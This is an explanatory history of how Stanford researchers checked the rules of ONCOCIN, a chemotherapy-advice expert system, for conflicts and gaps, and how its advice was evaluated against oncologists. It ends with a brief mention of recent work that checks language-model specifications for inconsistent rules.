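# Checking an Expert System's Rules for Consistency and Completeness: Stanford's ONCOCIN Work

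## ONCOCIN and the ways its rules could be wrong

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy for cancer patients. An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human experts. A group at Stanford University began work on ONCOCIN in mid-1979 and installed it for preliminary use in May 1981, as Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues reported that year in *ONCOCIN*. The program held most of its knowledge as if-then rules, and a wrong rule could lead it to recommend a wrong dose. While the team was still writing the rules, three of its members, Motoi Suwa, A. Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe, wrote a second program to search them for contradictions and gaps. The errors such a search can catch depend on how ONCOCIN stored and used its rules and on how mistakes got into them.

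### Rules kept apart from the program

The main parts of an expert system of this type are a rule base, which holds the knowledge, and an inference engine, the program that applies it to a particular case. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of the Stanford group's earlier system for choosing antibiotics, gives the basic form of a rule as "if A and B, then C." The engine links rules into chains. It can work forward from the facts of a case to conclusions, or backward from a question to the facts that would settle it, and ONCOCIN did both.

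The two parts were separated because of practical trouble with DENDRAL, a Stanford chemistry program of the 1960s. In its earliest version, carbon's atomic weight of 12 was written into a piece of program code called WEIGHT. Whenever the chemists needed a new element or isotope, someone had to rewrite the code. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a history of how the group built its systems, the programmers solved this by moving such facts into lists that the code looked up, which made adding a fact trivial.

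Randall Davis, who worked on MYCIN, gave two further reasons for a strict division. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), he argued that it lets a medical expert discuss medicine without discussing programming, and that it lets a builder replace one body of knowledge with another. The division is not completely clean, however. Davis conceded that the way an engine works strongly influences what people write in the rules, and the MYCIN team found that an expert writing a new rule sometimes had to understand how the engine would use it.

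More important for checking, rules stored in a fixed format are data, so a program other than the inference engine can read them too.

### A clinic with too many pages

Research hospitals give much of their chemotherapy in clinical trials. Around 1980 nobody knew the best treatment for most cancers, so oncologists randomly assigned patients to different treatments and recorded how each patient responded. Each trial has a written plan, called a protocol, that specifies when the patient should come to the clinic, which drugs or radiation to give, which laboratory tests to run, and when and how to change the treatment.

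Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues wrote in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that a typical protocol ran 40 to 60 pages and that a single treatment could involve as many as eight to ten drugs. A major cancer center might use 30 to 60 protocols, or 1,200 to 3,600 pages in all, and a doctor could need any of them for the next patient. Clinics tried to keep the documents at hand, but on busy days doctors often worked out doses and tests from memory. As a result, some patients had avoidable side effects and others got too little treatment. This also harmed the trials, because patients did not always receive the therapy that the design called for.

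ONCOCIN was meant to apply the relevant pages of the protocol while the doctor was deciding on treatment. After examining a patient, the doctor typed the findings into an on-screen copy of the flowsheet, the form the clinic already used to record trial data. A program called the Interviewer handled the screen and keyboard. It passed the entries to another program, the Reasoner, which applied the rules and sent back a recommendation. The doctor could read an explanation and then accept the advice or change it, and ONCOCIN recorded any change. A doctor therefore decided on every dose before a patient received it. It is unclear how much protection this gave, since a doctor who needed the program because the protocol was too long to remember might not notice a dose that departed from it.

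The builders liked this field partly because much of the knowledge was already on paper. They began with the protocols for Hodgkin's disease and the non-Hodgkin's lymphomas. They also wrote the rules for Stanford's most complex protocol, for oat cell carcinoma of the lung, in only a month.

### Rule 75

Rule 75, which appears in several of the group's publications, shows the format well. It assigns a value to a parameter, a named quantity such as a white blood count or a drug dose. Here the parameter is the "current attenuated dose", where "attenuated" means reduced.

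| Part of the rule | Content in Rule 75 |
|---|---|
| Parameter | The current attenuated dose |
| Context | Any drug in MOPP or in PAVe, two drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease |
| First condition | The patient is starting the first treatment cycle after an aborted one |
| Second condition | The blood counts give no reason to reduce the dose |
| Action | Set the parameter to 75 percent of the previous dose |

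ONCOCIN checks the rule's conditions only if its context applies, which means the drug under consideration must belong to MOPP or PAVe. The first condition is a reason for caution, because something went wrong last time, and the second is a reason not to reduce the dose further. If both hold, a patient whose last dose was 100 milligrams per square meter of body surface gets 75.

That figure is an intermediate result. ONCOCIN calculated a dose by following a fixed list of steps, which the team called a control block. It first found the current attenuated dose, then the units, the maximum allowable dose, the route of administration and the number of days, and finally did a computation using the patient's body surface area. A mistake in Rule 75 would carry through to that final computation.

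The computer stored the rule as a set of labeled entries in LISP, the programming language used for most AI work at the time. The second condition, for example, tested whether the parameter NORMALCOUNTS had the value YES. Each type of test came with a description of what made it succeed, so a program could work out which combination of values would trigger Rule 75 without trying the rule on real or invented patients.

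Several rules might conclude a value for the same parameter in the same context, so the order in which ONCOCIN tried them mattered. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe three classes of rules in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*. ONCOCIN first tried initial rules, which give a value that holds by definition in the context. It then tried normal rules, which include Rule 75. It tried default rules last, and these supplied the usual value if no other rule had succeeded. Rule 78 is a default rule for the same parameter as Rule 75. It covers all drugs and applies when the blood counts call for a reduction. It scales down the previous dose by the lower of two figures, one for white cells and one for platelets.

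ONCOCIN stopped trying rules for a parameter as soon as one succeeded and gave it a value. MYCIN, by contrast, gathered evidence from every rule relevant to a question, and its rules carried numerical weights called certainty factors. ONCOCIN's first version needed no weights because it encoded only what the protocols specified and treated every value as certain.

Stopping at the first rule that succeeds keeps the reasoning simple, but it can hide mistakes. Suppose two normal rules apply to the same patient and give different doses. ONCOCIN uses the dose from whichever rule it tries first and never runs the other, so the recommendation shows no sign of the conflict. A default rule can also hide an omission. If the builders forgot a normal rule for some unusual situation, a default may supply a dose that looks ordinary.

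### How mistakes got into the rules

Suwa and colleagues found that errors could arise at each stage of getting knowledge into ONCOCIN. A doctor acquired the knowledge through study and practice, then tried to state it formally, usually with the help of a knowledge engineer, a programmer who specializes in turning expertise into rules. Finally, somebody typed the rules into the system.

The expert may be wrong, may know only part of what the rule base needs, or may hold inconsistent views. In Rule 75, for example, an oncologist might have given 75 percent when the right figure was 50. Examining the rules alone would not expose this error, because the resulting rule would be well formed and might agree with every other rule in the system.

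Rules can also be wrong because the expert and the engineer misunderstand each other. The expert typically does not understand computers, and the engineer does not understand oncology. An engineer might think an "aborted" cycle includes one that the doctor had only postponed, and neither would have reason to mention it. Suwa and colleagues observed that such confusions often go unrecognized until the system makes a visible error. *Knowledge Engineering* adds that the words an expert uses to explain a subject to a novice are probably inadequate for solving hard problems in it, so the trouble can start with the first interview.

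The last source of error is typing mistakes, which were frequent, in spelling or in the grammar of the rule language. A computer can easily catch some of these, such as a parameter name that does not exist. A mistake that produces a legal rule is harder to catch. If someone entered the wrong drug combination as the context of Rule 75, the rule would look fine on its own but apply to the wrong patients.

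Written protocols removed only some of the guesswork. Shortliffe and colleagues noted that translating even a detailed protocol into rules raised many questions, which the team depended on Stanford's oncologists to answer.

### Finding errors by running cases

Before ONCOCIN, the Stanford group looked for bad rules mainly by watching a system work. An expert suggested rules and the engineer entered them. The two then ran old cases to see whether the changes had broken anything, ran new cases until a problem appeared, and repeated the process. The MYCIN team built an indexed library of test cases and ran them in batches overnight.

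Davis's program TEIRESIAS helped experts trace a wrong answer to the faulty rule. In one session that Davis published, MYCIN had named two bacteria as likely causes of an infection, and an expert rejected one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which applied only if the general category of the organism was unknown. The expert replied that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. TEIRESIAS then showed the two existing rules that might have established it. The expert judged that both were correct and that neither should have succeeded for this patient. The only remaining explanation was a missing rule, so the expert typed one in. Davis had created the gap beforehand by deleting a rule, so the session shows how a single case can narrow the search, but it isn't an example of finding an unknown error.

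TEIRESIAS also compared each new rule with a summary of existing rules on the same subject and suggested conditions that the rule's author might have forgotten. Infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely, but much of it went into EMYCIN, the group's general toolkit for building systems like MYCIN. EMYCIN could print a trace of the reasoning in a case, let an expert review and correct the conclusions, and compare the results with stored correct answers.

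EMYCIN also did some checking without cases. When a builder entered a rule, EMYCIN corrected misspelled names and rejected illegal values. It then compared the rule with others that concluded about the same parameter, to see whether any of them directly contradicted it or made it superfluous. Stanford researchers were therefore already comparing rules with one another when the ONCOCIN team took up the idea. But EMYCIN's comparison was limited. It checked each rule as it was entered and did not look for possible situations that no rule covered.

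Running cases tests only what those cases contain. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* that thorough testing is essential, but that even hundreds of runs can rarely guarantee a rule base free of errors. Work on MYCIN provided some evidence for this. The group added code, largely written by Jan Aikins, that counted how often each rule succeeded, and some rules never did. A few of these contained mistakes, while others covered circumstances too unusual to appear in any test case. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, much of an expert's skill lies in such rules.

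ONCOCIN's builders also had a more immediate difficulty, because at first they had no system to run. Davis developed TEIRESIAS when MYCIN was already working and had an extensive set of rules. A team that built on EMYCIN got a finished inference engine and could try out cases with only a skeletal rule base. The ONCOCIN team had decided against EMYCIN because it was designed for a single consultation at one point in time. Cancer patients returned repeatedly over many months, and the advice depended on how their measurements changed. So the team designed its own rule format and its own program to apply the rules. Such a system may be unable to handle even a simple case until most of its rules, including the mistaken ones, are in place. A static check, which examines the rules without running the system, could begin as soon as some rules were written.

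### The system right and the right system

Software engineers distinguish between verification and validation, which people often confuse. Preece gives the conventional definitions in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. Verification checks that a system meets its stated specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Preece credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with describing verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system.

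Verification and validation overlap, since a badly built system is unlikely to be the right one, but they call for different kinds of evidence. Preece regards verification as essentially objective and validation as partly a matter of judgment, because somebody has to compare formal rules with an expert's informal knowledge. *Expert System Verification and Validation* takes a broad definition of verification from earlier work on software testing, which requires showing that a system is consistent, complete and correct. A program that reads only the rules can look for inconsistencies and gaps, but to find out whether 75 percent is the correct figure, it would need to compare the rules with something outside them.

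The natural standard for checking ONCOCIN's rules was the protocol. If the protocol specifies 75 percent and the rule concludes 75 percent, the rule is correct as far as verification goes. Only oncologists could judge whether doctors who follow it treat their patients well. The protocols also left some decisions open. For a patient with serious side effects from the drug vincristine, the lymphoma protocols advised only that the doctor consider substituting another drug, velban, and gave no guidance on how to decide. The team could copy that instruction faithfully into a rule, but the doctor would still have to make the decision without the rule's help.

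## How the Stanford rule checker worked and what it found

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's checker contained no medical knowledge and had no access to the protocols. It searched ONCOCIN's rules for patterns that would be suspicious in a rule base on any subject. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece regards this generality as the program's important feature, and says it is generally believed to be the first verification tool for systems of this kind.

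### Four kinds of fault

Suwa and colleagues defined four faults:

- Conflict: two rules succeed in the same situation and conclude different values for the same parameter.
- Redundancy: two rules succeed in the same situation and conclude the same thing.
- Subsumption: two rules conclude the same thing, but one has extra conditions and so succeeds only when the other does.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a conclusion and no rule covers it.

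Subsumption is the least obvious of these. For example, one rule might set a dose of 250 if the blood counts are normal, and another might set 250 if the counts are normal and the patient is in the first cycle of treatment. Whenever the second rule succeeds, the first gives the same dose.

To detect a fault involving a pair of rules, a program has to work out whether both could succeed for the same patient. Missing rules are harder to find because the program needs a list of every situation that calls for a conclusion, and the rules describe only the situations that someone thought of. The Stanford checker worked around this by building its list from the conditions in the existing rules.

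### Building the table

The checker began by sorting the rules into sets. All the rules in a set concluded a value for the same parameter in the same context, such as the current attenuated dose of one drug in one drug combination. Rules from different sets cannot conflict, because they either set different parameters or apply to different treatments, so the checker could examine each set separately. It then took three steps:

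1. It collected every parameter that appeared in the conditions of the rules in the set. These became the columns of a table.
2. It wrote out every possible combination of values for those parameters, one to a row, and listed beside each combination the rules that would succeed and the values they would conclude.
3. It searched the table for the four faults, then displayed it with a summary of what it had found.

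A row with two different conclusions suggests a conflict, a row with the same conclusion twice suggests redundancy or subsumption, and an empty row suggests a missing rule. The checker recomputed the columns on each run, so a new rule with a new condition changed the table immediately. TEIRESIAS, by comparison, relied on fixed summaries of a rule base that was already nearly complete.

The method depends on every patient belonging to exactly one row. This was true in ONCOCIN because the program treated each value as certain and a parameter could have only one value at a time; for example, blood counts either call for a lower dose or they don't. If a rule in one row succeeds, rules that are only in other rows must fail. Suwa and colleagues point out that this would not hold in a system built with EMYCIN, which could draw conclusions with less than complete certainty. MYCIN, for instance, might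 conclude that two bacteria were both likely causes of the same infection, which would place the patient in two rows. Rules in those rows could both succeed and contradict each other, and a search that took one row at a time would miss the contradiction.

The other difficulty is the size of the table. The number of rows is the product of the numbers of values that the parameters can take, so three yes/no parameters give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, ten give 1,024, and 20 give 1,048,576. If there are *p* parameters with *m* values each, the table has *m* to the power *p* rows. A single rule doubles the table for its whole set if it adds a yes/no condition that the other rules don't use. Comparing rules in pairs takes much less computation, since *n* rules make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 21 for seven rules and 44,850 for 300. The search for missing rules therefore limits the method.

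Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, analyzed the checker and found it unclear how the Stanford team had programmed this search. They concluded that however it was programmed, checking every combination becomes intractable when there are many parameters and values. It was feasible for ONCOCIN because the contexts divided the rules into small sets. Other rule bases do not divide so well. Preece's group had two, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90 percent of the rules concluded values for one parameter and so would have shared a single context.

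If a table was too big for the screen, the Stanford checker split it into smaller ones by holding some parameters constant. This made the table easier to read but left just as many rows to examine.

### Seven rules for cytoxan

The example that Suwa and colleagues published concerns cytoxan, a brand of the drug cyclophosphamide, given as part of a combination called CVP. Somebody had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had introduced errors. The checker could examine the whole rule base or, as here, only the rules that a change affected. Seven rules concluded the current attenuated dose for cytoxan in CVP, and their conditions used three parameters:

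- NORMALCOUNTS is YES if the blood counts give no reason to reduce the dose, and NO if they do.
- CYCLE is the number of the current chemotherapy cycle.
- SIGXRT is the number of cycles since the patient had significant radiation treatment.

CYCLE and SIGXRT can be any whole number, but 1 was the only value that appeared for either in the seven rules. The checker therefore gave each two values, 1 and OTHER. The third and sixth cycles, for example, both count as OTHER. Three parameters with two values each produce the eight rows below. The doses are in milligrams per square meter of body surface.

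| Row | NORMALCOUNTS | CYCLE | SIGXRT | Rules that apply and the doses they conclude | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | YES | 1 | 1 | Rule 80: 250. Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C2 | NO | 1 | 1 | Rule 667: 250, reduced for low counts. Rule 67: the same | Redundancy |
| C3 | YES | 1 | OTHER | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C4 | NO | 1 | OTHER | None | Missing rule |
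| C5 | YES | OTHER | 1 | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C6 | NO | OTHER | 1 | Rule 600: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 69: that figure, reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| C7 | YES | OTHER | OTHER | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C8 | NO | OTHER | OTHER | None | Missing rule |

In row C6, which contains the most serious fault, two rules give different doses for patients who have low blood counts, have recently had radiation, and are past their first cycle. If the previous dose was 240 and the counts require a reduction to 75 percent, Rule 600 gives 240, the lower of 250 and the previous dose, while Rule 69 gives 180, which is 75 percent of the previous dose. Both are normal rules, so the dose depends on which one ONCOCIN tries first. The disagreement would affect every patient in this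 row and would be widest for those with the lowest counts. With a reduction to 25 percent, the two doses would be 240 and 60.

The checker reported the pair without identifying which rule was wrong. A person reading the table who knows what low blood counts mean might suspect Rule 600, because it gives patients with low counts the same dose that Rule 82 gives patients with normal counts in row C5.

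In row C2, Rules 667 and 67 conclude the same dose, so the patient gets it whichever rule runs. Two rules also apply in row C1, and with a previous dose of 240 they would give 250 and 290. The checker did not mark this as a conflict because Rule 76 is a default rule. ONCOCIN tries it only after all the normal rules have failed, and in this row Rule 80 always succeeds. The same is true of Rules 82 and 76 in row C5. If the checker had not distinguished normal rules from default rules, it would have reported two false conflicts in a table of eight rows.

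Rows C4 and C8 are empty. Both describe patients whose low counts call for a reduction and who are not in the first cycle after radiation. For C4, the checker drafted a rule in English with all three conditions filled in and the dose left blank. If the situation needed a rule, an expert could supply the dose and add the rule to the rule base.

Rule 78, the default rule for any drug when the blood counts call for a reduction, appears to cover both of these rows. Shortliffe and colleagues print it in another chapter of the 1984 book that reprinted the checker article. The example's set of seven rules does not include Rule 78. If it did, neither row would have been empty. The reliability of a missing-rule report therefore depends on whether the table was built from all the relevant rules.

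Suwa and colleagues do not identify the rule that had just been added. The redundancy and the conflict involve four different rules, so one new rule cannot have caused both, and at least one of these faults must have existed before the latest change. They also do not say whether the table came from ONCOCIN's actual rules at some stage or from a set prepared for demonstration, so the rate of four marked rows out of eight cannot be assumed to be typical.

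### When a default fills the gap

The checker treated a row as covered even if its only rule was a default. Only Rule 76 applies in rows C3 and C7, and neither row has a mark. The table would look the same whether the oncologists wanted that dose or somebody forgot to write a normal rule for one of the rows.

A smaller example in the same article concerns the drug DTIC in a combination called ABVD. The parameter is the percentage of the dose to give when the white blood count is low. The conditions are numerical ranges, which the checker drew as bands along a scale. Rule 33 sets the dose at 25 percent if the count is at least 1,500 but below 2,000, and Rule 24 sets it at 50 percent for a band just above that. The default is 100 percent. The checker's summary reported no problems.

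Neither rule covers a count below 1,500. By this table alone, a patient with a count of 1,600 would get a quarter of the dose, while a patient with a count of 1,000, who is in more danger, would get the full dose by default. ONCOCIN may well have had other rules that postponed treatment at such a low count, in which case the default would do no harm. But those rules would set a different parameter and so belong to a different table. An oncologist looking at the bands could immediately see the need to check how low counts are handled, so the table is worth displaying even when the summary lists no problems.

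### Errors and false alarms

Suwa and colleagues held that, of the three faults involving pairs of rules, only conflict is guaranteed to be a true error. Redundancy does no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, which stops at the first rule that succeeds. But if the protocol later changed the cytoxan dose in row C2 from 250 to 200, and somebody corrected Rule 67 but overlooked Rule 667, the two rules would conflict. In a system with certainty factors, redundant rules do harm immediately, because the system counts the same evidence twice and assigns too much certainty to the conclusion.

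Subsumption can be intentional. In a system that weighs evidence, an expert may write a general rule and then a more specific one to add a little weight in special cases. Preece and colleagues describe another deliberate use, where the inference engine tries the specific rule first and falls back on the general one. They would still have a checker warn about this use, because it depends on a rule order that may be undocumented and that a different engine might not follow.

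A redundant pair of rules can also result from another mistake. Preece and colleagues describe a rule that looks redundant only because its author left out a condition. In the cytoxan table, if whoever wrote Rule 667 meant it for patients who were not just out of radiation but entered the wrong value for SIGXRT, that error would explain both the redundancy in C2 and the gap in C4. Deleting the apparently redundant rule would then remove the warning but leave the error in place.

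The checker could report a rule as missing when none was needed, because it assumed that every combination of values needed a rule. Suwa and colleagues give the examples of pregnant males, who are impossible by definition, and alcoholic infants, who do not exist in practice. If two of ten yes/no parameters can never both be YES, 256 of the 1,024 combinations are impossible. When the 1984 chapter appeared, Suwa and colleagues were still planning to let experts tell the program how parameters were related, so that it could leave out such combinations.

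Impossible rows also weaken the claim about conflict. Two rules conflict when they succeed in the same situation with contradictory results, and if that situation can arise, at least one of them must be wrong. But the checker compared rules on every row, including rows that no patient could match, where a contradiction would affect no one. Preece is more cautious than the Stanford researchers and classes conflicting rules, along with redundant and missing ones, as anomalies, which deserve careful examination but do not necessarily indicate faults.

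The checker produced a list of possible problems for an expert to review. Suwa and colleagues wanted the expert to mark the real problems and explain why the other items were acceptable, and they wanted the program to store those explanations for use in later checks.

### What the team reported

The team built the checker and ONCOCIN's rule base at the same time and ran the checker periodically as they added rules. Suwa and colleagues report that it suggested missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, most of which had the wrong context. A rule entered for the wrong drug combination went into the wrong table. The checker could catch the mistake only if the rule conflicted with or duplicated a rule that belonged there, or if its absence left an empty row in the correct table.

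In one useful false alarm, the checker proposed a missing rule for a combination of values that made no sense. Discussing why led the team to realize that several separate yes/no parameters were really alternative values of a single parameter. The paper does not name the parameters, but suppose there were three, giving a table with eight rows. If no more than one can be YES at a time, only four of those rows are possible, and one parameter with four values describes them all. Merging the parameters makes the table smaller and prevents anyone from writing a rule for a meaningless row.

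The engineers and the oncologists both found the tables much easier to interpret than rules read one at a time, and the tables made the rule base easier to modify. The cytoxan example makes this plausible, because someone reading the seven rules in sequence would have to remember three conditions for each to notice that none covers row C8.

All of this comes from the people who built the program. They do not report how many missing rules the checker found, how many of its warnings were false alarms, or how many rules it examined. They also did not compare it with other methods, such as having a second oncologist read the rules or running the rules on old cases, so there is no way to tell how many of these errors the team would have caught anyway. Ten years later, Preece and colleagues wrote that the program had detected "a number of anomalies" in ONCOCIN, but they cited the same article and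 added no count.

### Mistakes that leave no mark

The checker could find a wrong value, such as a mistaken percentage in Rule 75, only when another rule gave a different dose for the same patient. A well-organized rule base has few such overlaps.

The table also has no column for a factor that none of its rules mentions. If the cytoxan dose should depend on how well the patient's kidneys work, but no rule in the set refers to the kidneys, the checker will list eight combinations instead of 16. An expert could fill in all eight rows and the set would count as complete. Similarly, if patients past their sixth cycle need special treatment but no rule mentions the number six, the table groups them under OTHER. "Complete" here means that the rules cover every combination of the distinctions they already make. The checker can remind an expert of a missing combination, but it can't detect that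 the rules leave out a factor that matters.

Finally, the checker examined each table separately, although ONCOCIN chained rules together, using the conclusion of one rule as a condition of another. Preece and colleagues identify this as a main limitation. If one rule derives A from B and another derives B from A, the two rules belong to different tables, so the inference engine can loop even when neither table contains a fault. The checker could also miss redundant rules. If one rule derives B from A and another derives C from B, a third that derives C directly from A is redundant. The checker would miss this because the two rules that conclude C have different conditions, and the rule linking those conditions is in another table.

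## Whether ONCOCIN's rules gave good advice

A rule base with no conflicts or gaps can still recommend the wrong treatment, so researchers also had to evaluate ONCOCIN's advice. David Hickam and colleagues did this in *The Treatment Advice of a Computer-Based Cancer Chemotherapy Protocol Advisor* (1985). They compared the treatment doctors gave with the treatment ONCOCIN recommended for 415 visits by 39 lymphoma patients. The visits took place before the clinic started using ONCOCIN, so the program's advice could not have influenced the doctors.

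ONCOCIN and the doctors agreed on treatment in 189 visits, or 46 percent. The disagreements in the other 226 visits do not show who was right, so four oncologists rated a sample of the treatments without knowing whether a doctor or ONCOCIN had chosen them. Where the treatments differed, the doctors' received an average rating of 3.10 and ONCOCIN's 3.06. Over all visits, the oncologists considered 78 percent of the doctors' treatments and 79 percent of ONCOCIN's to be ideal or acceptable.

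The second comparison includes the visits where the two chose the same treatment, so it makes them look more alike than the first does. If the one-point gap came entirely from the 226 disagreements, the gap among those visits would be about two points, which is still small.

By this measure ONCOCIN was about as good as the clinic's doctors. But the raters found roughly a fifth of the treatments in each set less than acceptable, so matching the doctors doesn't mean its advice was always correct. It is a little surprising that the program didn't do better than the doctors, since it had the whole protocol stored and they were busy and working from memory. Its main fault suggests one reason why it didn't.

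### The protocol's definition of normal

Chemotherapy lowers a patient's blood counts, and the next treatment may have to wait until they recover. ONCOCIN delayed treatment until the counts met the written protocol's definition of normal, but the experts accepted lower counts. A doctor who followed the protocol closely would have made the same mistake as the program.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the protocol defined a normal white count as at least 4,000 but the experts were willing to treat at 3,500. ONCOCIN would advise delaying treatment for a patient with a count of 3,700, whom the experts would have treated that day.

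The Stanford checker could not have found this fault. In the simplest case, its table would have one condition, whether the counts are normal. One rule concludes "treat" in the YES row and another concludes "delay" in the NO row, so the table has no conflict, redundancy or empty row. Lowering the threshold to 3,500 would move the patient with 3,700 from the NO row to the YES row, but the table would look the same. If the checker showed the counts as numerical bands, as it did for the drug DTIC, an oncologist might notice the threshold and question it, but the checker would still have no way to test which threshold was better.

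Comparing the rule with the protocol would not have helped either, because the two agreed. The rule passed verification, and the fault was in the specification. *Expert System Verification and Validation* makes the general point that an expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge, and the model can be wrong even when the software is completely verified.

ONCOCIN's behavior had some merit, though. A doctor who treats earlier than the protocol allows may help the patient but make the trial's results harder to interpret, so someone mainly concerned with the trial might have wanted the program to keep the stricter threshold.

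Hickam and colleagues do not report whether the rules they tested had passed the checker, so their ratings cannot show whether checking improved the advice. To find out, they would also have needed ratings of the advice that an unchecked version of the rules gave for the same visits.

### How far to trust the ratings

Agreement among the four oncologists varied widely. Hickam and colleagues measured it with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It ranged from .11 to .79. If two raters each approved 80 percent of treatments, they would agree on 68 percent by chance alone, both approving 64 percent and both rejecting 4 percent. A kappa of .11 would then mean that they agreed on about 72 percent of treatments, and a kappa of .79 on about 93 percent.

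*The Problem of Evaluation*, an account of the Stanford group's tests of MYCIN, explains that when judges disagree a lot, scores bunch together in the middle whatever the quality of the work. This makes a real difference harder to detect, so the near tie between 3.10 and 3.06 is weaker evidence of equal quality than it looks.

The group had already had the same problem with MYCIN. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists from other institutions rated treatments for ten difficult cases of meningitis, also without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student, reanalyzed the ratings and found that two specialists agreed on whether a treatment was acceptable only 59 percent of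 the time. Chance alone would have produced about 50 percent agreement, because the specialists approved a little over half of all the treatments.

The difference between 79 and 65 percent doesn't show that ONCOCIN was the better program. The meningitis cases were deliberately hard, and most of the patients had no visible organism in their spinal fluid to guide the choice of drug. For ONCOCIN's patients, a protocol had already laid out the treatment in detail.

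Earlier evaluations of MYCIN show why ratings of a program's advice should be compared with ratings of doctors' advice. In two studies of blood infections, experts approved about 75 percent of MYCIN's advice, which disappointed the team because they thought a program should reach at least 90 percent before doctors used it on patients. They didn't learn until the later meningitis study that Stanford's own specialists also fell well short of 90 percent. The judges in the blood infection studies also knew that they were assessing a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is." Hickam and colleagues avoided both problems by having the doctors and the program rated together and hiding which was which.

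Their study was weaker than the meningitis one in another respect, because all four raters worked at Stanford. Critics of the first MYCIN study had objected that its judges came from the place where the program was developed, since prescribing habits differ between regions. The same objection applies to the finding about delays. Treating at lower counts may have been a Stanford custom, and oncologists elsewhere might have sided with the protocol.

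The study also did not measure what happened to the patients, and it could not have compared outcomes, because no patient received ONCOCIN's treatment where it differed from the doctors' choice. *The Problem of Evaluation* defends using expert opinion as a standard on the grounds that some patients die despite the best available care and others improve despite the wrong drug. That is a good reason not to judge a program by a few outcomes, and 39 patients would have been too few. But the ratings show only that ONCOCIN's advice agreed with expert opinion at Stanford, which could have been wrong, since the trials were still testing which treatments worked best.

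### How other builders tested their systems

Few expert systems of the time had even this much evidence behind them. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists only MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a program from the research institute SRI International, as the main examples of systems whose decisions had undergone a structured evaluation.

Many builders also had nothing like a protocol to check their rules against. A survey by David Hamilton, Keith Kelley and Chris Culbert found that 52 percent of systems had no documented requirements, meaning no written statement of what the system was supposed to do. The three worked at IBM and NASA's Johnson Space Center and wanted to know how to test the expert systems planned for a space station. They published the full results in 1991 and gave the main percentages in a summary, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* (Kelley, Hamilton and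 Culbert). *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) includes the 52 percent figure in a table credited to two publications from 1991.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The system had no documented requirements | 52% |
| Prototypes or similar tools served as the requirements | 43% |
| An expert in the field checked the knowledge base | 59% |
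| The team tested what the system did (functional testing) | 66% |
| The team designed tests around the system's internal parts (structural testing) | 44% |
| The system was less accurate than expected | 75% |
| The system was less accurate than the human expert | 62% |

If nobody has written down what a system should do, there is little to verify it against. Tsai and colleagues point out that the only option left is to validate the system against experts or users. The team could still search its rules for conflicts and gaps, but it could not trace a bad threshold to a document the way Hickam and colleagues could.

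The structural testing was also weaker than the 44 percent suggests. In follow-up interviews, Kelley and colleagues learned that many developers had tried to write cases covering all the important rules but had never measured which rules ran. Developers generally tested each rule as if it stood alone, and nobody seemed to have tested how rules interacted, so they could easily have missed a pair like the two cytoxan rules that gave different doses for the same patient.

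These numbers have weaknesses too. Seventy people responded, 93 percent of them developers, and 73 percent of the systems were in aerospace, so the 52 percent may not hold for medicine. The accuracy figures are respondents' estimates, not blinded ratings. French, Culbert and Hamilton admit in a later paper, *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, that they could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high. Of the respondents who gave an opinion, 96 percent thought their system was at least as reliable as ordinary software.

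The NASA and IBM team then tried to improve matters by teaching a four-day workshop on more than fifty testing techniques and working directly with two NASA projects. In one project, the same flight controller was usually the expert, the developer and the user, and people saw requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend." The team helped this group draft a requirements document for a program that monitored the space shuttle's electrical equipment, but the group did not seem to keep up the approach as well as the team had hoped. In the other project, no prototype got far enough for anyone to assess its correctness. French and colleagues called the results moderately successful at best.

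### Specifications written in prose

Researchers have recently started checking the documents in which companies set out how their language models should behave. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and sorted them into 32 overlapping groups. They then had a language model search each group for a situation in which two rules apply and no response can satisfy both. The search produced 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires the code to run. Nobody could put such rules into a table like ONCOCIN's, because their conditions are open-ended situations described in ordinary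 prose rather than a short list of parameters with fixed values. Translating them into formal logic also often loses their exceptions, defaults and distinctions between "may," "should" and "must."

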